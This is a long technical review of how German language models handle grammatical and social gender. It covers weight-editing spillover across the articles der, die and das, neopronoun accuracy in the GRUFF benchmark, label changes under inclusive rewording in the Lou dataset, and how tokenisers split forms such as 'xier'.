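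In German, "sie" can mean "she", "they" or, with a capital letter, the polite "you". It can also refer to objects such as "die Gabel", so training sentences would need strict filtering to isolate the gender of a person. An edit based on job titles would run into the token problem whenever a title such as "Krankenpflegerin" (female nurse) consists of several tokens.

### Which of these methods have reached German

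Of the methods in this section, only retraining on plainly swapped text has published results on reducing gender stereotypes in German language models. The models tested were multilingual BERT and XLM-R, both small and old by current standards, and the two studies of multilingual BERT disagree about whether the method helps. There appear to be no German tests of repaired swaps, local contrastive editing, or GRADIEND for reducing stereotypes, though Drechsel and colleagues have used GRADIEND to study the grammar of German articles.

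Work on representations has gone a little further. 2DAMA reduced stereotypes in translation into German. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) also worked through representations, and used German sentence pairs to test Aya Expanse, a newer next-word model with 8 billion weights.

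## What a weight edit does to der, die and das

German models rarely make agreement mistakes with ordinary words. Mewes and colleagues, for example, found near-perfect agreement between nouns and the traditional pronouns. But a correct sentence does not show how the model produced it, which matters for editing. If the model uses the same weights for "der" as masculine nominative, feminine dative and feminine genitive, an edit aimed at one of these uses will change the other two.

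Drechsel and colleagues tested this on the six singular forms of "the", using GRADIEND, a method that turns gradients into a weight change. They edited grammar, not stereotypes, so their results are only indirect evidence about debiasing, but the results do show how far the effects of a weight edit in German can spread beyond the sentences it was meant to change.

### One edit for each pair of cells

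Each edit switches between two of the twelve cells in the table of singular articles. The two cells differ in either gender or case, but not both. Switching between the masculine and feminine nominative exchanges "der" and "die". So does switching between the feminine nominative and dative, which makes it possible to compare edits that exchange the same two words for different grammatical reasons. The main comparison covers 19 edits in each of six models, which have between 109 million and 3.2 billion weights. Four of the models are German (GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT and GermanGPT-2) and two are multilingual (EuroBERT and LLaMA 3.2). GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA predict the next word, and the others predict missing words within a text.

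The training sentences came from the German Wikipedia. The program spaCy labelled the gender and case of each article, which gave between 16,000 and 61,000 sentences per gender-case cell. For the two cells of an edit, GRADIEND compared the gradients for the right article and the other one. Drechsel and colleagues used the gradient for the wrong article as GRADIEND's input, because the models often gave the right article such a high probability that its gradient was close to zero.

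The training also included sentences from the other ten cells, with the right article as both answers. The difference between the two gradients is then zero, so GRADIEND learns to output no change. Drechsel and colleagues call this a "do-not-change" constraint, but it applies only to what GRADIEND outputs when it receives a gradient from, say, a feminine dative sentence. To make the edit, the researchers instead set GRADIEND's internal number h to 1 or −1, and nothing in the training penalised the resulting change for its effect on feminine dative sentences.

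### Local, rule-like and spillover effects

Drechsel and colleagues looked for three patterns. A local effect changes only the cell the edit was trained on. A rule-like effect extends to related cells in a grammatically consistent way. In spillover, the edit swaps the same two words in contexts that have nothing in common with the trained cell except the article. For an edit that pushes the masculine nominative from "der" to "die", these articles should become more probable:

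| Context | Right article | Local | Rule-like | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | der | die | die | die |
| Masculine accusative | den | – | die | – |
| Masculine dative | dem | – | der | – |
| Masculine genitive | des | – | der | – |
| Feminine dative | der | – | der | die |
| Feminine genitive | der | – | der | die |

The rule-like column shows what would happen if the edit made the model treat masculine nouns as feminine. Feminine articles would replace masculine ones in every case, and feminine nouns would keep their correct articles.

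"Sie hilft der Frau" (she helps the woman) shows why spillover matters. The verb "helfen" takes the dative, so "der" is right. Suppose a model gives "der" a score five points higher than "die" and ignores all other words. An edit for masculine subjects that also pushes "die" upwards here would have these effects:

| Push towards "die" | Lead of "der" over "die" | Probability of "die" |
|---|---|---|
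| None | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 point | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 points | 1 | 26.9% |
| 6 points | −1 | 73.1% |

A small weight edit leaves "Sie hilft der Frau" intact, but a large one changes it to the ungrammatical "Sie hilft die Frau", even though nobody meant to change anything about women or the dative.

### How far the edits reached

To avoid damaging the models, Drechsel and colleagues considered only edits that kept at least 99 percent of a model's original performance on neutral text. They chose the one that most increased the probability of the intended article. The neutral text consisted of 9,570 news sentences without articles, other determiners or third-person pronouns.

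Each entry gives the average change in the probability of "die", in percentage points, after the edit from "der" to "die" trained on the masculine and feminine nominative. The effect size (Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation) follows in brackets.

| Model (weights) | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
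| GermanBERT (109 million) | 0.04 (0.30) | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.01) |
| GermanGPT-2 (124 million) | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.00 (−0.03) |
| EuroBERT (212 million) | 7.36 (0.60) | 0.48 (0.21) | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| GBERT (336 million) | 0.13 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.14) | 0.01 (0.11) | −0.02 (0.00) |
| ModernGBERT (1.1 billion) | 10.67 (0.69) | 7.28 (0.52) | 3.09 (0.38) | 1.26 (0.14) |
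| LLaMA (3.2 billion) | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.12) |

The probability of "die" rose by a statistically significant amount in feminine dative and genitive sentences in all six models, so the edit's effect was not limited to the trained cell. In GermanBERT, the effect in the dative was about half as large as in the trained cell (0.16 against 0.30).

Most of the shifts are tiny. In GermanBERT, an effect size of 0.30 corresponds to a change of 0.04 percentage points, which nobody would notice in the model's writing. The effect size is this large because the probability of "die" is close to zero in these sentences and hardly varies. In neutral text, the probability of "die" rose by 0.05 points, slightly more than in the trained cell, but the effect size was only 0.01 because the probability varies much more between sentences.

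ModernGBERT is the exception, with an unintended rise of 7 points in the feminine dative. Another edit, trained to change the feminine dative "der" to the neuter dative "dem", made "dem" 27 points more probable in feminine dative sentences. This was intended, but it pushes the model strongly towards the ungrammatical "Sie hilft dem Frau". Both edits passed the check on neutral text, but that text contains no articles, so the check cannot detect wrong ones.

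Scores on SuperGLEBer, a collection of 29 German language tasks, barely changed for most models. GermanBERT's score fell from 70.7 to between 70.1 and 70.2, each with a margin of error of 0.4 points. EuroBERT's score fell by up to 1.3 points, from 68.3 to 67.0. Drechsel and colleagues did not run this test on ModernGBERT, where the edits had the largest effects, or on LLaMA.

Drechsel and colleagues also mapped how all six articles changed in all twelve cells. The clearest conflict with a rule was that "der" gained probability in the feminine dative and genitive in every model except LLaMA. The paper labels this map as the edit from "der" to "die", but its discussion fits the reverse edit, from "die" to "der". If that edit had made the model treat feminine nouns as masculine, "dem" and "des" should have gained probability in those two cells and "der" should have lost it. Other changes fit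 a rule, such as a rise in "des" in the masculine genitive. They conclude that the edits produced a mix of rule-like effects and spillover.

### Which weights the edits change most

GRADIEND's edits change every weight at least slightly. To compare two edits, Drechsel and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights that each one changes most and counted how many appear in both lists. For each pair of articles, they reported the two edits with the largest overlap.

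Averaged over the six models, this overlap ranged from 75.1 percent for "das" and "des" to 89.9 percent for "der" and "dem". For "der" and "die" it was 84.0 percent. The control group averaged 38.9 percent. It consisted of four edits between cells with four different articles: "die" and "das" in the accusative, and "der" and "dem" in the dative.

The control group is a useful test because it includes edits that make the same grammatical change with different words. For example, switching between feminine and neuter means exchanging "die" and "das" in the accusative but "der" and "dem" in the dative. If the most affected weights represented gender itself, these two edits should share many of them. Yet even the most similar control edits shared far fewer weights than edits that exchange the same two words. The control edits also overlapped less in lists of up to 10,000 weights, so the result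 does not depend much on the length of the lists.

But an overlap of 38.9 percent is still large, since two random selections of 1,000 weights from GermanBERT's 109 million would share about 0.01 weights on average. The control overlap in GermanBERT was 27.4 percent, which means many of the same weights affect articles in general.

### Does spillover show memorisation?

Drechsel and colleagues asked whether the models follow grammatical rules or have memorised which article tends to occur in which context. They conclude that rules alone are unlikely to explain the models' behaviour and that the models rely at least partly on memorisation. The spillover does occur, but it does not settle whether the models use rules or memorisation.

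A model that follows the rule perfectly would work out the noun's gender and case, look up the right cell and then raise the score of the word in that cell. Since "der" is a single word in the model's vocabulary, its three cells could all lead to the same final step. An edit that weakens this step would make "der" less likely in all three cells, even though the model still worked out gender and case correctly. Edits that exchange the same two words would also change many of the same weights. Spillover and weight overlap are therefore to be expected both from a rule-following model with a shared final step and from a model that has memorised word patterns.

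English models provide some evidence for such a step. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They used sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into a short list of components called features. In Pythia-70M, a small English model, they found features for "plural noun" and separate ones for "generate a plural verb". Removing these features from a plural subject made the model write a singular verb, though some features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Two larger models gave similar results. If German models also separate grammatical information from the step that writes the word, an edit could disrupt that step without changing the information.

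The German results contain a hint of this too. Two of the edits start from "der" in the masculine nominative, but one pushes towards the dative "dem" and the other towards the genitive "des". Neither was trained to change feminine nouns. These are the changes in ModernGBERT, in percentage points:

| Edit | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "der" to "dem" | 6.85 | 7.22 | 0.65 |
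| From "der" to "des" | 0.57 | 0.11 | 2.62 |

"Dem" spilled over mainly into the dative and "des" mainly into the genitive. If the edit had replaced one word with another regardless of context, the two feminine columns should look alike. The difference suggests that the model still used case. In the feminine dative, "dem" has the right case and the wrong gender, so it probably has a higher probability before the edit than it does in the genitive, and the same increase in its score then adds more probability. If "dem" starts at 2 percent in one sentence and 0.2 percent in another, raising its score by 0.1 adds about 0.2 percentage points in the first and 0.02 in the second.

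Effect sizes follow the same pattern in GermanBERT, EuroBERT and LLaMA, but in GBERT only "des" follows it, and in GermanGPT-2 neither word does, so the pattern is only suggestive. Drechsel and colleagues measured only articles. Measuring adjectives and pronouns after the edit would separate the two explanations better. If an edit changed the gender that a model assigns to "Mann", it should also make "eine neue Mann" more likely.

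Other experiments also suggest that models learn more than memorised word pairs. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) introduced invented nouns into French models. After one or two examples with a gendered article, the models chose the right forms of adjectives and participles for the new noun, although they could not have memorised these combinations. The learning mainly changed the new noun's vector, which suggests that the noun carries its gender as a general property that other parts of the model use.

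Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, tested whether shared word forms make a model more prone to errors in number agreement. In "Die Stellungnahme gegen die Demonstrationen" (the statement against the demonstrations), the verb should be singular, but the nearby plural noun can lead people to use a plural verb. People make this mistake more often after "die Demonstrationen", which could also be a subject, than after the dative "den Demonstrationen". GermanGPT-2, one of the models in the article study, did not show this difference. A plural noun lowered the surprisal of the incorrect plural verb (the negative logarithm of its probability) by 0.60 with "die" and 0.66 with "den". The paper's abstract says that the German results reproduce the human pattern, but these figures do not. They suggest that an ambiguous article does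 not always make a model more prone to agreement errors, though the test concerned number, not gender.

The choice between rules and memorisation may be too narrow. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people often depart from strict rules and that a model can generalise without them. German speakers also have to memorise that "Löffel" is masculine and "Gabel" feminine before they can apply any rule to either noun. Under either explanation, the practical finding for developers is that editing one use of an article can change its other uses.

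### Labels, the added classifier and model size

Drechsel and colleagues checked the training labels of 20 sentences per cell by hand and found 82 percent correct (the appendix gives 83 percent). Genitive labels were the least accurate because the software often confused masculine and neuter "des". Such errors could make edits look more alike than they are, especially edits involving "des".

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the spillover from "der" to "die". Of the 23 articles in the sample that the software labelled as feminine dative, only one was actually a masculine nominative. If the edit affected only such mislabelled articles, the average shift in the feminine dative would be about 4 percent of the shift in the trained cell, but in ModernGBERT it was 68 percent.

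The results for the two next-word models, GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA, are less reliable because they come from a small classifier that Drechsel and colleagues added to predict the articles. It scored only about 0.30 to 0.45 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts all six articles equally and has a maximum of 1. GRADIEND also separated the sentences less clearly in these models, with a correlation between its internal number h and the expected value of 0.51 to 0.71, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 in the three German gap-filling models. The shifts were measured in the added classifier's predictions, so they don't show how the edit would change the text these two models write.

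This makes it hard to judge whether larger models have less spillover, as Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest. They base this mainly on LLaMA, the largest model, which did not show the unexpected rise in "der" in the feminine dative and genitive. But the edit from "der" to "die" had little effect on LLaMA anywhere. Its effect size in the feminine dative was 60 percent of that in the trained cell, about the same proportion as in GermanBERT (53 percent). On neutral text, the effect size was larger than in the trained cell (0.12 against 0.10). ModernGBERT, the second-largest model, had the strongest spillover. These results do not establish a trend with size, and all the models in the study are far smaller than current chatbots.

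### Grammatical features shared between languages

In multilingual models, an edit made for one language may also affect others. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. They trained classifiers to read properties such as gender, number and tense from the middle layer, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that have grammatical gender.

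To test how much the classifiers depended on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. The average accuracy for Llama fell to 61 percent, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64 percent.

Changing a single feature while Llama translated sentences between languages including English, French and German often switched a masculine form to a feminine one or the reverse. It rarely affected number or tense, but it did not always work, and some extreme values led to broken text. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote, so finding gender information with a classifier is not enough to show that editing it will change the output.

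The classifiers learned from labels for every word with a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues studied the gender of people instead in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), using sentences such as "Mary lied because she". In four models, they searched separately in each language for one direction in the representations that controls the choice between "he" and "she", then tried each direction in the other languages. It still shifted the pronoun, far more than in control tests with unrelated words, and the effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The languages included German, and one of the models was the same 3.2-billion-weight LLaMA that Drechsel and colleagues edited.

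This seems to conflict with the translation experiment by Limisiewicz and colleagues, in which an edit based on English prompts barely reduced stereotypes in German. Perhaps the languages share the information that Mary is a woman but not the associations between jobs and gender. The two studies also used different models and methods. Either way, an edit made in English may still change German.

### English "he" and "she" and German grammatical gender

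A language model could also connect the gender of people with the grammatical gender of nouns. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) looked for such a link in multilingual BERT. They trained GRADIEND on many word pairs, including the English "he" and "she" and the German articles, then tested the encoder trained on one pair with gradients from another. If an encoder trained on "he" and "she" puts gradients from masculine German articles on the "he" side and those from feminine articles on the "she" side, the model's gradients for the two kinds of gender have something in common.

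The two were partly aligned, but only in some German cases. Drechsel and Herbold take this as a sign that social and grammatical gender are not fully separate in the model. The results varied little when they repeated the training with different random seeds. But they included no null controls, such as a comparison with word pairs unrelated to gender, so it is unclear how much alignment would appear by chance. They present the link as a hypothesis.

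Even a genuine link would not have to involve a stereotype, since "der" often appears with "Mann" and "die" with "Frau". The link becomes a problem when it also affects people whose gender the text leaves open. According to *Beyond Content* (2025), the grammatical gender of a word in the prompt changed how many women and men image generators depicted, in German and in four other languages with grammatical gender. Some chat models likewise wrote more about women after "die Person" than after "der Mensch".

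A debiasing edit meant to weaken the link between nurses and "she" could also change how the model uses German articles, including those of nouns for objects. Nobody appears to have measured this. The article study offers a way to do so, which is to compare the probabilities of all six articles in all twelve cells before and after the edit. The same check would be useful for pronouns and possessives, which have even more uses than articles. "Ihr", for example, can mean "her", "their", "to her" or the plural "you". A test on text without articles and pronouns, like the one used to approve ModernGBERT's edits, would not detect such errors.

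## How well models handle gender-inclusive nouns and pronouns

German writers use "der" and "die" in almost every sentence, forms such as "Lehrer\*innen" (teachers) far less often, and neopronouns such as "xier" hardly ever. A language model's training text therefore contains many examples of the articles and almost none of the neopronouns. Two German test collections, GRUFF and Lou, show how much this affects performance.

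### Choosing a pronoun for a person already named

Mewes and colleagues built GRUFF around 60 job titles, four ways of forming the noun and four sets of pronouns:

| Noun | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Possessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Der Tierarzt (vet, masculine) | er | ihn | ihm | seine |
| Die Tierärztin (feminine) | sie | sie | ihr | ihre |
| De Tierarzte (De-e system) | en | en | em | ense |
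| Dier Tierarzt\*in (star form) | xier | xien | xiem | xiese |

A test item opens with a sentence that introduces a person and a pronoun, such as "Die Tierärztin benötigte Kaffee, weil sie sehr früh aufgestanden war" (the vet needed coffee because she had got up very early). It ends with another sentence about the vet, in which the pronoun is missing. Up to five distracting sentences can come in between, about another person whose pronoun is always different from the right answer, such as a pet owner who uses "xier".

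The researchers wrote 240 sentences with a gap, one for each job and grammatical case, and 40 templates for the other sentences. They adapted about half of this material from the English test in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024). The parts combine into more than seven million items, so they tested samples. Three German speakers filled 600 of the gaps without a mistake.

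Four of the seven models were gap-filling models (two sizes of GBERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-R), and three were next-word models (SauerkrautLM with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion). For each item, the researchers put each of the four pronouns into the gap and used the model to calculate the sentence's average log probability per token. The pronoun with the highest average counted as the model's answer.

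When there was no opening sentence, the models chose the correct pronoun nearly every time after masculine and feminine nouns. After De-e and star nouns they scored close to zero, even though either neopronoun counts as correct there in GRUFF. For example, they almost always used "er" or "sie" in a sentence about "dier Tierarzt\*in".

An opening sentence that contained the neopronoun helped a great deal. These are the averages over all items with an opening sentence, whether they had no distracting sentences or as many as five:

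| Pronoun | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| er | 66.5% | 10.6 |
| sie | 63.2% | 12.6 |
| xier | 66.7% | 29.5 |
| en | 23.5% | 26.1 |

On average, models handle "xier" as well as "er", but the standard deviation for "xier" is almost three times as large, and some of its results are very poor. The differences between "er", "sie" and "xier" are not statistically significant, but models do significantly worse with "en".

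Models may also be able to repeat "xier" without knowing how to use it. Each gap sentence was combined with only 10 of the 40 templates, apparently those in the same grammatical case. If so, a model could fill the gap correctly by copying "xiem" from the opening sentence, without knowing that it is the dative of "xier".

### The effect of distracting sentences

The scores for "er" and "sie" are surprisingly low, since the same models were nearly perfect without any context. The noun next to the gap still determines the pronoun. After "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass", the vet's pronoun has to be "sie", however the pet owner is referred to. But when the context included a sentence about the pet owner, the models often chose a different pronoun.

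In most errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun. With one distracting sentence, this mistake accounted for 81 to 86 percent of errors in the gap-filling models and 57 to 75 percent in the next-word models. These models therefore have a strong tendency to make pronouns agree, but a recently used pronoun can override it, which a test on single sentences would not reveal.

Models may confuse pronouns less often in ordinary German than in GRUFF. When one person in a GRUFF item has "er", the other can have "sie", "en" or "xier", so about two thirds of the distracting pronouns are neopronouns that the models have rarely seen. GRUFF's averages therefore do not show how often a model would mix up "er" and "sie" in a text with only those two.

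Mewes and colleagues also report that gap-filling models were most distracted by two sentences in German, but by just one in English, and they attribute this extra resistance to German gender marking. However, their figures give distraction errors only as a share of errors. In the smaller GBERT model, that share rose from 86 percent with one distracting sentence to 95 percent with two, which could happen even if the number of distraction errors fell.

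### Why more gender marking went with less stereotyping

GRUFF suggests that models show less gender bias in German than in English, even though German marks gender much more widely. In the English test, models were significantly better at repeating "he" than "she", and they did worse still with singular "they" and the neopronoun "xe". In German, the difference between "er" and "sie" was small and not significant.

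Mewes and colleagues explain this by the number of gender cues. "The vet" can refer to anyone, so an English model has to use a pronoun from an earlier sentence. If it doesn't, its prediction may follow a stereotype about vets instead. In "die Tierärztin", both the article and the noun mark the gender again right before the gap. The explanation is plausible, and the paper cites a similar result for Spanish.

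Some jobs drew models towards "ihn" (him) or "sie" (her) against the gender of the noun. Models leaned towards "ihn" for hairdressers and chefs, and towards "sie" for cashiers and stockbrokers. The results for hairdressers and stockbrokers go against the usual stereotypes. The ranking of jobs by the strength of this pull also changed with grammatical case, with no significant correlation between cases in any model. GRUFF has only one gap sentence per job and case, so the wording of that sentence may matter more than the job.

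GRUFF tests only whether a stereotype overrides a gender stated in the text. It has no items that leave the gender unstated, where stereotypes can influence a translation most. A model that translates "the doctor" as "der Arzt" and "the nurse" as "die Krankenpflegerin" whenever the gender is unstated could still get a perfect score.

### Chat and reasoning models

GRUFF's three next-word models are tuned to follow instructions, but the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences and did not test any model as a chatbot. GRUFF also did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

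Results for newer models come from English. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), older and smaller models often replace a neopronoun with "he" or "she", or leave it out. GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro used the right pronoun more often, but were still much less accurate with neopronouns than with "he" and "she". *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions trained to reason step by step. The training helped, but the models still scored only just above random guessing on difficult pronoun tests.

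The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and may well repeat "xier" reliably when a user introduces it, but there appear to be no published German results confirming this.

### When a reworded text gets a different label

A program that sorts texts only has to treat "Konsument\*innen" (consumers) as it treats "Konsumenten", without writing inclusive forms itself. *The Lou Dataset* tests this with 600 German texts, mostly political opinions and social media comments, each containing at least one gendered word. Annotators rewrote every text in the pair form, the star form, a neutral form and De-e, and a program turned the stars into colons and underscores. This gave 3,600 new texts for seven tasks, such as recognising toxic comments or judging whether a writer supports a proposal.

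The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 or earlier. They trained ten gap-filling models on texts in their original wording and prompted six next-word models, including GPT-4o, with instructions but no examples. They then compared each model's label for the original text with its label for the reworded one.

On average, 4.6 percent of the labels changed. The highest rate was 10.9 percent, for toxic comment detection with the colon form. German models changed the fewest labels and English models the most, with multilingual models in between. The underscore caused fewer changes than the star or colon, although a reader would treat all three alike.

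Overall performance changed less, with average changes in F1 score ranging from −1.0 to +4.0 points. Forms that name several genders raised the score in 17 of 20 combinations of wording and model type, and the gender star produced the largest gain. Neutral wording and De-e raised it in only 5 of 10 combinations, and De-e caused the largest losses.

The gains do not mean that gender stars make a text easier to understand. Each task has only 200 test texts, so one percentage point of accuracy is two texts. Changes can also cancel out. If 10 of 200 labels go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a tenth of the labels have changed.

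The changed labels matter more to the people affected than the average does. In a manual check, the rewording never changed the correct label, so when a filter calls a comment about "Politiker:innen" toxic but accepts the same comment about "Politiker" (politicians), one of the two decisions must be wrong. If such a filter removes comments, the way people write plurals can affect whether others can read their comments.

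A developer can test for this by running both wordings through the system and counting the differences. The model's confidence in its label for the original text averaged 91 percent where the label changed and 96 percent where it stayed the same, so sending uncertain cases to a person would catch some of the changes. Another remedy would be to add reworded texts to the training data, but Lou did not test this. Developers can still use older test collections to choose between models, because the ranking of the 16 models hardly changed (correlations were at least 0.95).

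Lou does not compare inclusive rewording with other small edits. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change a model's label, and without knowing how often that happens, it is hard to say how much of the 4.6 percent is specific to inclusive language.

### How tokenisers split inclusive forms

Some of these difficulties may begin with the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces.

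GBERT's tokeniser separates punctuation from letters before it looks up any word pieces, so "Lehrer\*innen" becomes at least three tokens, "Lehrer", "\*" and "innen". Because "innen" starts a new unit, it gets the same token as the ordinary word "innen" (inside). The ending of "Lehrerinnen" gets a different token, if the tokeniser splits that word at all. The model therefore cannot simply transfer what it has learned about the feminine plural, and has to learn from examples that "innen" after a star belongs to a word for people.

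Nobody appears to have published how a German model's tokeniser splits "xier", but English has close parallels. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a widely used type of tokeniser keeps "he", "him", "his" and "xe" whole, but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xir" into "x" and "ir". It would probably split "xier" in a similar way, for instance into "x" and "ier".

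Splitting a pronoun into subword tokens makes agreement harder to learn because the tokens also occur in unrelated words, so their vectors mix information from all of those words. The forms "xier", "xien" and "xiem" differ only in their last letter. If "x" is a separate token, case is marked only by a fragment that has many other uses, and the training data contains few examples of this one.

*The Lou Dataset* counts how many tokens each rewording adds to a text on average:

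| Wording | GBERT | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair form | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Star | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Colon | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Underscore | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Neutral wording | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| De-e | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The number of extra tokens had no clear relation to the effect on a model's labels. De-e adds the fewest tokens but caused the largest losses, while the pair form adds the most and uses only familiar words. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that translation models split feminine job titles into more tokens than masculine ones, yet the models in GRUFF had almost no trouble choosing "sie" after a feminine title. Rarity is a bigger problem than splitting, which seems to do little harm when the pieces appear together often enough.

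"En" may have the opposite problem, because it is short and looks familiar. Mewes and colleagues swapped the noun systems to test whether the unusual De-e nouns were the cause. "En" stayed at 23 percent with star nouns, and "xier" still reached 61 percent with De-e nouns, so the pronouns must be the cause. They suspect that "en" conflicts with the many other uses of these letters, such as the ending of German infinitives. That example is doubtful, since these models' tokenisers generally use different tokens for the same letters at the start and end of a word. The French, Spanish and Dutch word "en" is a more likely source of conflict in the multilingual models.

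GRUFF's scoring method could also favour "xier". It averages over tokens, and the second half of a split word is easy to predict once the first half is there. Suppose the rest of a sentence has ten tokens with log probabilities that add up to −30:

| Pronoun in the gap | Log probability of its tokens | Sum for the sentence | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| er (one token) | −1 | −31 | −2.82 |
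| x + ier (two tokens) | −3.5 and −0.05 | −33.55 | −2.80 |

"Xier" has the higher per-token average, although the model assigns "er" about 13 times the probability. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* avoids this problem in another German experiment by using only the first token of each word. It is unknown whether the effect changed GRUFF's results, but it would raise the score of "xier" and, if "en" is a single token, leave the score of "en" unchanged.

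### Whom a model expects after "Tierärzt\*innen"

Even a model that processes an inclusive noun without errors may still treat it as a word for men. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* tests this through coreference, where two expressions refer to the same people. Each test has two sentences. The first mentions a group, such as vets waiting on some steps, and the second says that some "Männer" (men), "Frauen" (women) or "Personen" (people) were in a good mood. The researchers used ten job titles in eight forms and measured the probability that Leo Mistral 7B, a German model that predicts the next word, assigned to each of the three words.

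"Männer" was the most probable word after all eight forms of the job title, including the feminine "Tierärztinnen". The choice among the three words explained 33 percent of the variation in log probability, while the match between the word and the form of the job title explained only 5 percent. In Qwen 2.5, the largest English model in the study, the match explained 19 percent.

Every inclusive form still made "Frauen" and "Personen" more probable than the masculine form did. The star raised the probability of "Frauen" the most. Although these forms are meant to include everyone, none made "Personen" more probable than "Frauen".

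The overall lead of "Männer" is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Unlike the log-probability score for gap-filling models, the measure does not correct for how common each word is in such sentences. The published German example also uses "einige Männer" (some men), which can introduce new people, while the English one uses "some of the men", which has to refer to the group already mentioned. After a sentence about female vets, "einige Männer" may mean other people on the steps. The shift between the eight forms is more informative, because word frequency and sentence structure are the same for all of them.

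In a small pilot, the same model wrote its own continuations, and the male lead was smaller. Of 160 continuations, 100 referred back to the group. The model often repeated the form it had just read. For example, a pair form tended to lead to another pair form. Inclusive forms, however, mostly led to neutral references. One researcher labelled all the texts, which came from only two sentence templates. The pilot fits GRUFF's finding that models are much better at repeating an unusual form than at choosing it unprompted.

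### Strengthening a form and teaching a new one

These results suggest that editing a model's weights could be a different task for star forms and neutral nouns than for the pronouns "xier" and "en". Star forms and neutral nouns occur in the training text, and models can continue them once they have started, so an edit would mainly have to make them more likely. With "xier" and "en", a model may not have learned the usage that the edit is supposed to strengthen.

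The difference shows up in the probabilities. Raising a token's score by three points multiplies its odds by about 20:

| Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% |

If a model writes a star after "Die Lehrer" in one case out of a hundred, such an edit would have a visible effect, but a neopronoun with odds of one in a million would still almost never appear. A much stronger edit could force the neopronoun into the text, but it would not teach the model when to use "xien" instead of "xier".

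Strengthening a known form is difficult in German because an edit would have to influence the text before the star as well. The plural article "die" already fits "Lehrer\*innen". In the singular, however, a next-word model has written "Der" before it reaches the noun, so making the star more probable would produce "Der Lehrer\*in", with a masculine article. For "Ärzt\*innen", the model has to leave out the final "e" of "Ärzte" before it reaches the star. Edits to earlier text can also have side effects, since Drechsel and colleagues found that even edits to a single article spread to other uses of it.

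The edit must also preserve the gender of specific people, so a text about one particular man should keep "Präsident". Even people get this wrong. When eight volunteers without linguistic training rewrote texts for Lou, a professional had to correct 17 percent of their versions, and 31 percent of the star forms in social media comments. Some had changed nouns that referred to a specific man, and others had written "Studenten\*innen" instead of "Student\*innen". Models probably learn from many similar mistakes in ordinary text.

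For teaching a new form, the best evidence is an English experiment by Ovalle and colleagues. They used Pythia, a family of next-word models, and trained it further on biographies in which they had replaced some of the pronouns with "xe", "xem" and "xir". In some versions, they also gave each form of "xe" a single new token. These are the results for the smallest model, with 70 million weights, when a tenth of the pronouns were replaced:

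| Training | "he" correct | "she" correct | "xe" correct | Wrong case of "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 72% | 1% | 79% |
| All weights, old tokens | 90% | 86% | 14% | 60% |
| All weights, new tokens | 95% | 83% | 38% | 57% |
| Token vectors only, old tokens | 86% | 73% | 17% | 71% |
| Token vectors only, new tokens | 85% | 72% | 54% | 60% |

Before training, the model did not treat "xe" as a pronoun. Given the choice, it put a word such as "the" or "these" in front of "xe" 85 percent of the time. With the old tokens, full training did not lower this rate, and training only the token vectors lowered it to 65 percent. With the new tokens, which keep the pronoun whole, the rate fell to 27 percent after full training and 35 percent after training only the token vectors. Whole tokens therefore help a model learn a rare pronoun, but only if the training text contains it.

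The last row has the best score for "xe" and the lowest for "he", which fell by 12 points. Ovalle and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for helping the group that the model served worst, but say that the right balance depends on the people affected. Someone developing a German model would likewise have to check whether the scores for "er" and "sie" fall.

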